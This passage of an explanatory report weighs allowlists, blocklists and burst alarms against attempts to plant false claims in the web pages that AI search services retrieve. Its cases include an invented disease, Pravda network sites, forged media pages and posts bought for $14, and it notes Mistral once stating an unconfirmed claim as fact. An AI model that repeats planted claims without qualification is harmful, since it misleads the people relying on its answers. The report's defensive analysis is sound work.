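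Choosing sites by type has the same weakness. In 2024 a researcher posted two papers about an invented disease on an academic networking site. ThePrint reports that within weeks Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were treating the disease as real, even though one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. Wikipedia would be on most allowlists, but people have added links to Pravda sites to its articles in many languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). An allowlist that includes Wikipedia can therefore let in the network's claims indirectly.

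Allowlists work well against forgeries if they check the exact web address. NewsGuard has counted 906 fake reports that used the names of real media. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that one imitated the French magazine Le Point, and that Google's AI overview presented its story as true three days later. A list that allowed only Le Point's own site would have kept the forgery out if it was on another address.

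Burst alarms work poorly against the Pravda network as a whole. A site that publishes hundreds of articles every day has a high usual rate, so another busy day doesn't stand out. An alarm that counts documents making the same claim could still catch a new story when dozens of the sites copy it within an hour.

Slower projects are even harder to catch this way. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), leaked documents describe a fake German-language Wikipedia with more than 200,000 pages, built by an organisation working for the Kremlin. The plan is to add about 500 articles a month, edited by hand according to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*. At that rate, the site would grow by about 0.25% a month, with the new articles spread over many subjects.

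The $14 campaign is the best candidate for burst detection, because 13 posts appeared in 28 minutes on a subject with no history. But the posts were spread across five sites, with between one and five on each, so only a company that searches all five could have seen the whole burst. It would have had about an hour to react. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for such clusters but did not test how many attacks this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

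The table gives a judgement of each safeguard, since nobody has tested all three on these cases:

| Case | Allowlist | Blocklist | Burst alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted comment on Reddit | Only if it leaves out Reddit | Only if it blocks Reddit | No |
| Hot-dog article | Yes, unless it includes the author's site | No, since the site had no bad record | No |
| Invented concept, on nine sites | Only if it leaves out sites the services often cite | No | Possibly, if it covers all nine |
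| Posts bought for $14 | Same as above | No | Probably, if it covers all five sites within the hour |
| Pravda's own pages | Yes | Mostly, until the addresses change | Only if it counts by claim |
| Pravda's claims on other sites | Only if those sites are not on it | No | Sometimes |
| Fake German Wikipedia | Yes | Yes, once someone identifies it | No |

For a narrow service, such as one answering questions about medicines, a short allowlist of sites with professional editors is the strongest of the three safeguards. A general search service would miss too much of the web if it relied on an allowlist. It can use a blocklist of known networks and an alarm to detect hurried campaigns, but it will still retrieve some planted pages and has to handle them sensibly.

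GDI found that Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted them in 60% of those answers and Mistral in 20%. When asked about Volnoye, Mistral at one point answered without qualification that Russia had taken the town. Claude traced every report it had found to the Russian Defence Ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

An operator can group pages that depend on the same original source and show the reader how many separate sources remain. A story on 150 Pravda sites would then count once, and an answer about hot dogs would list one journalist's own website as its only source. A true story that only a local newspaper has covered would also show a single source, so the system should present this as a lack of confirmation, not as evidence that the story is false.
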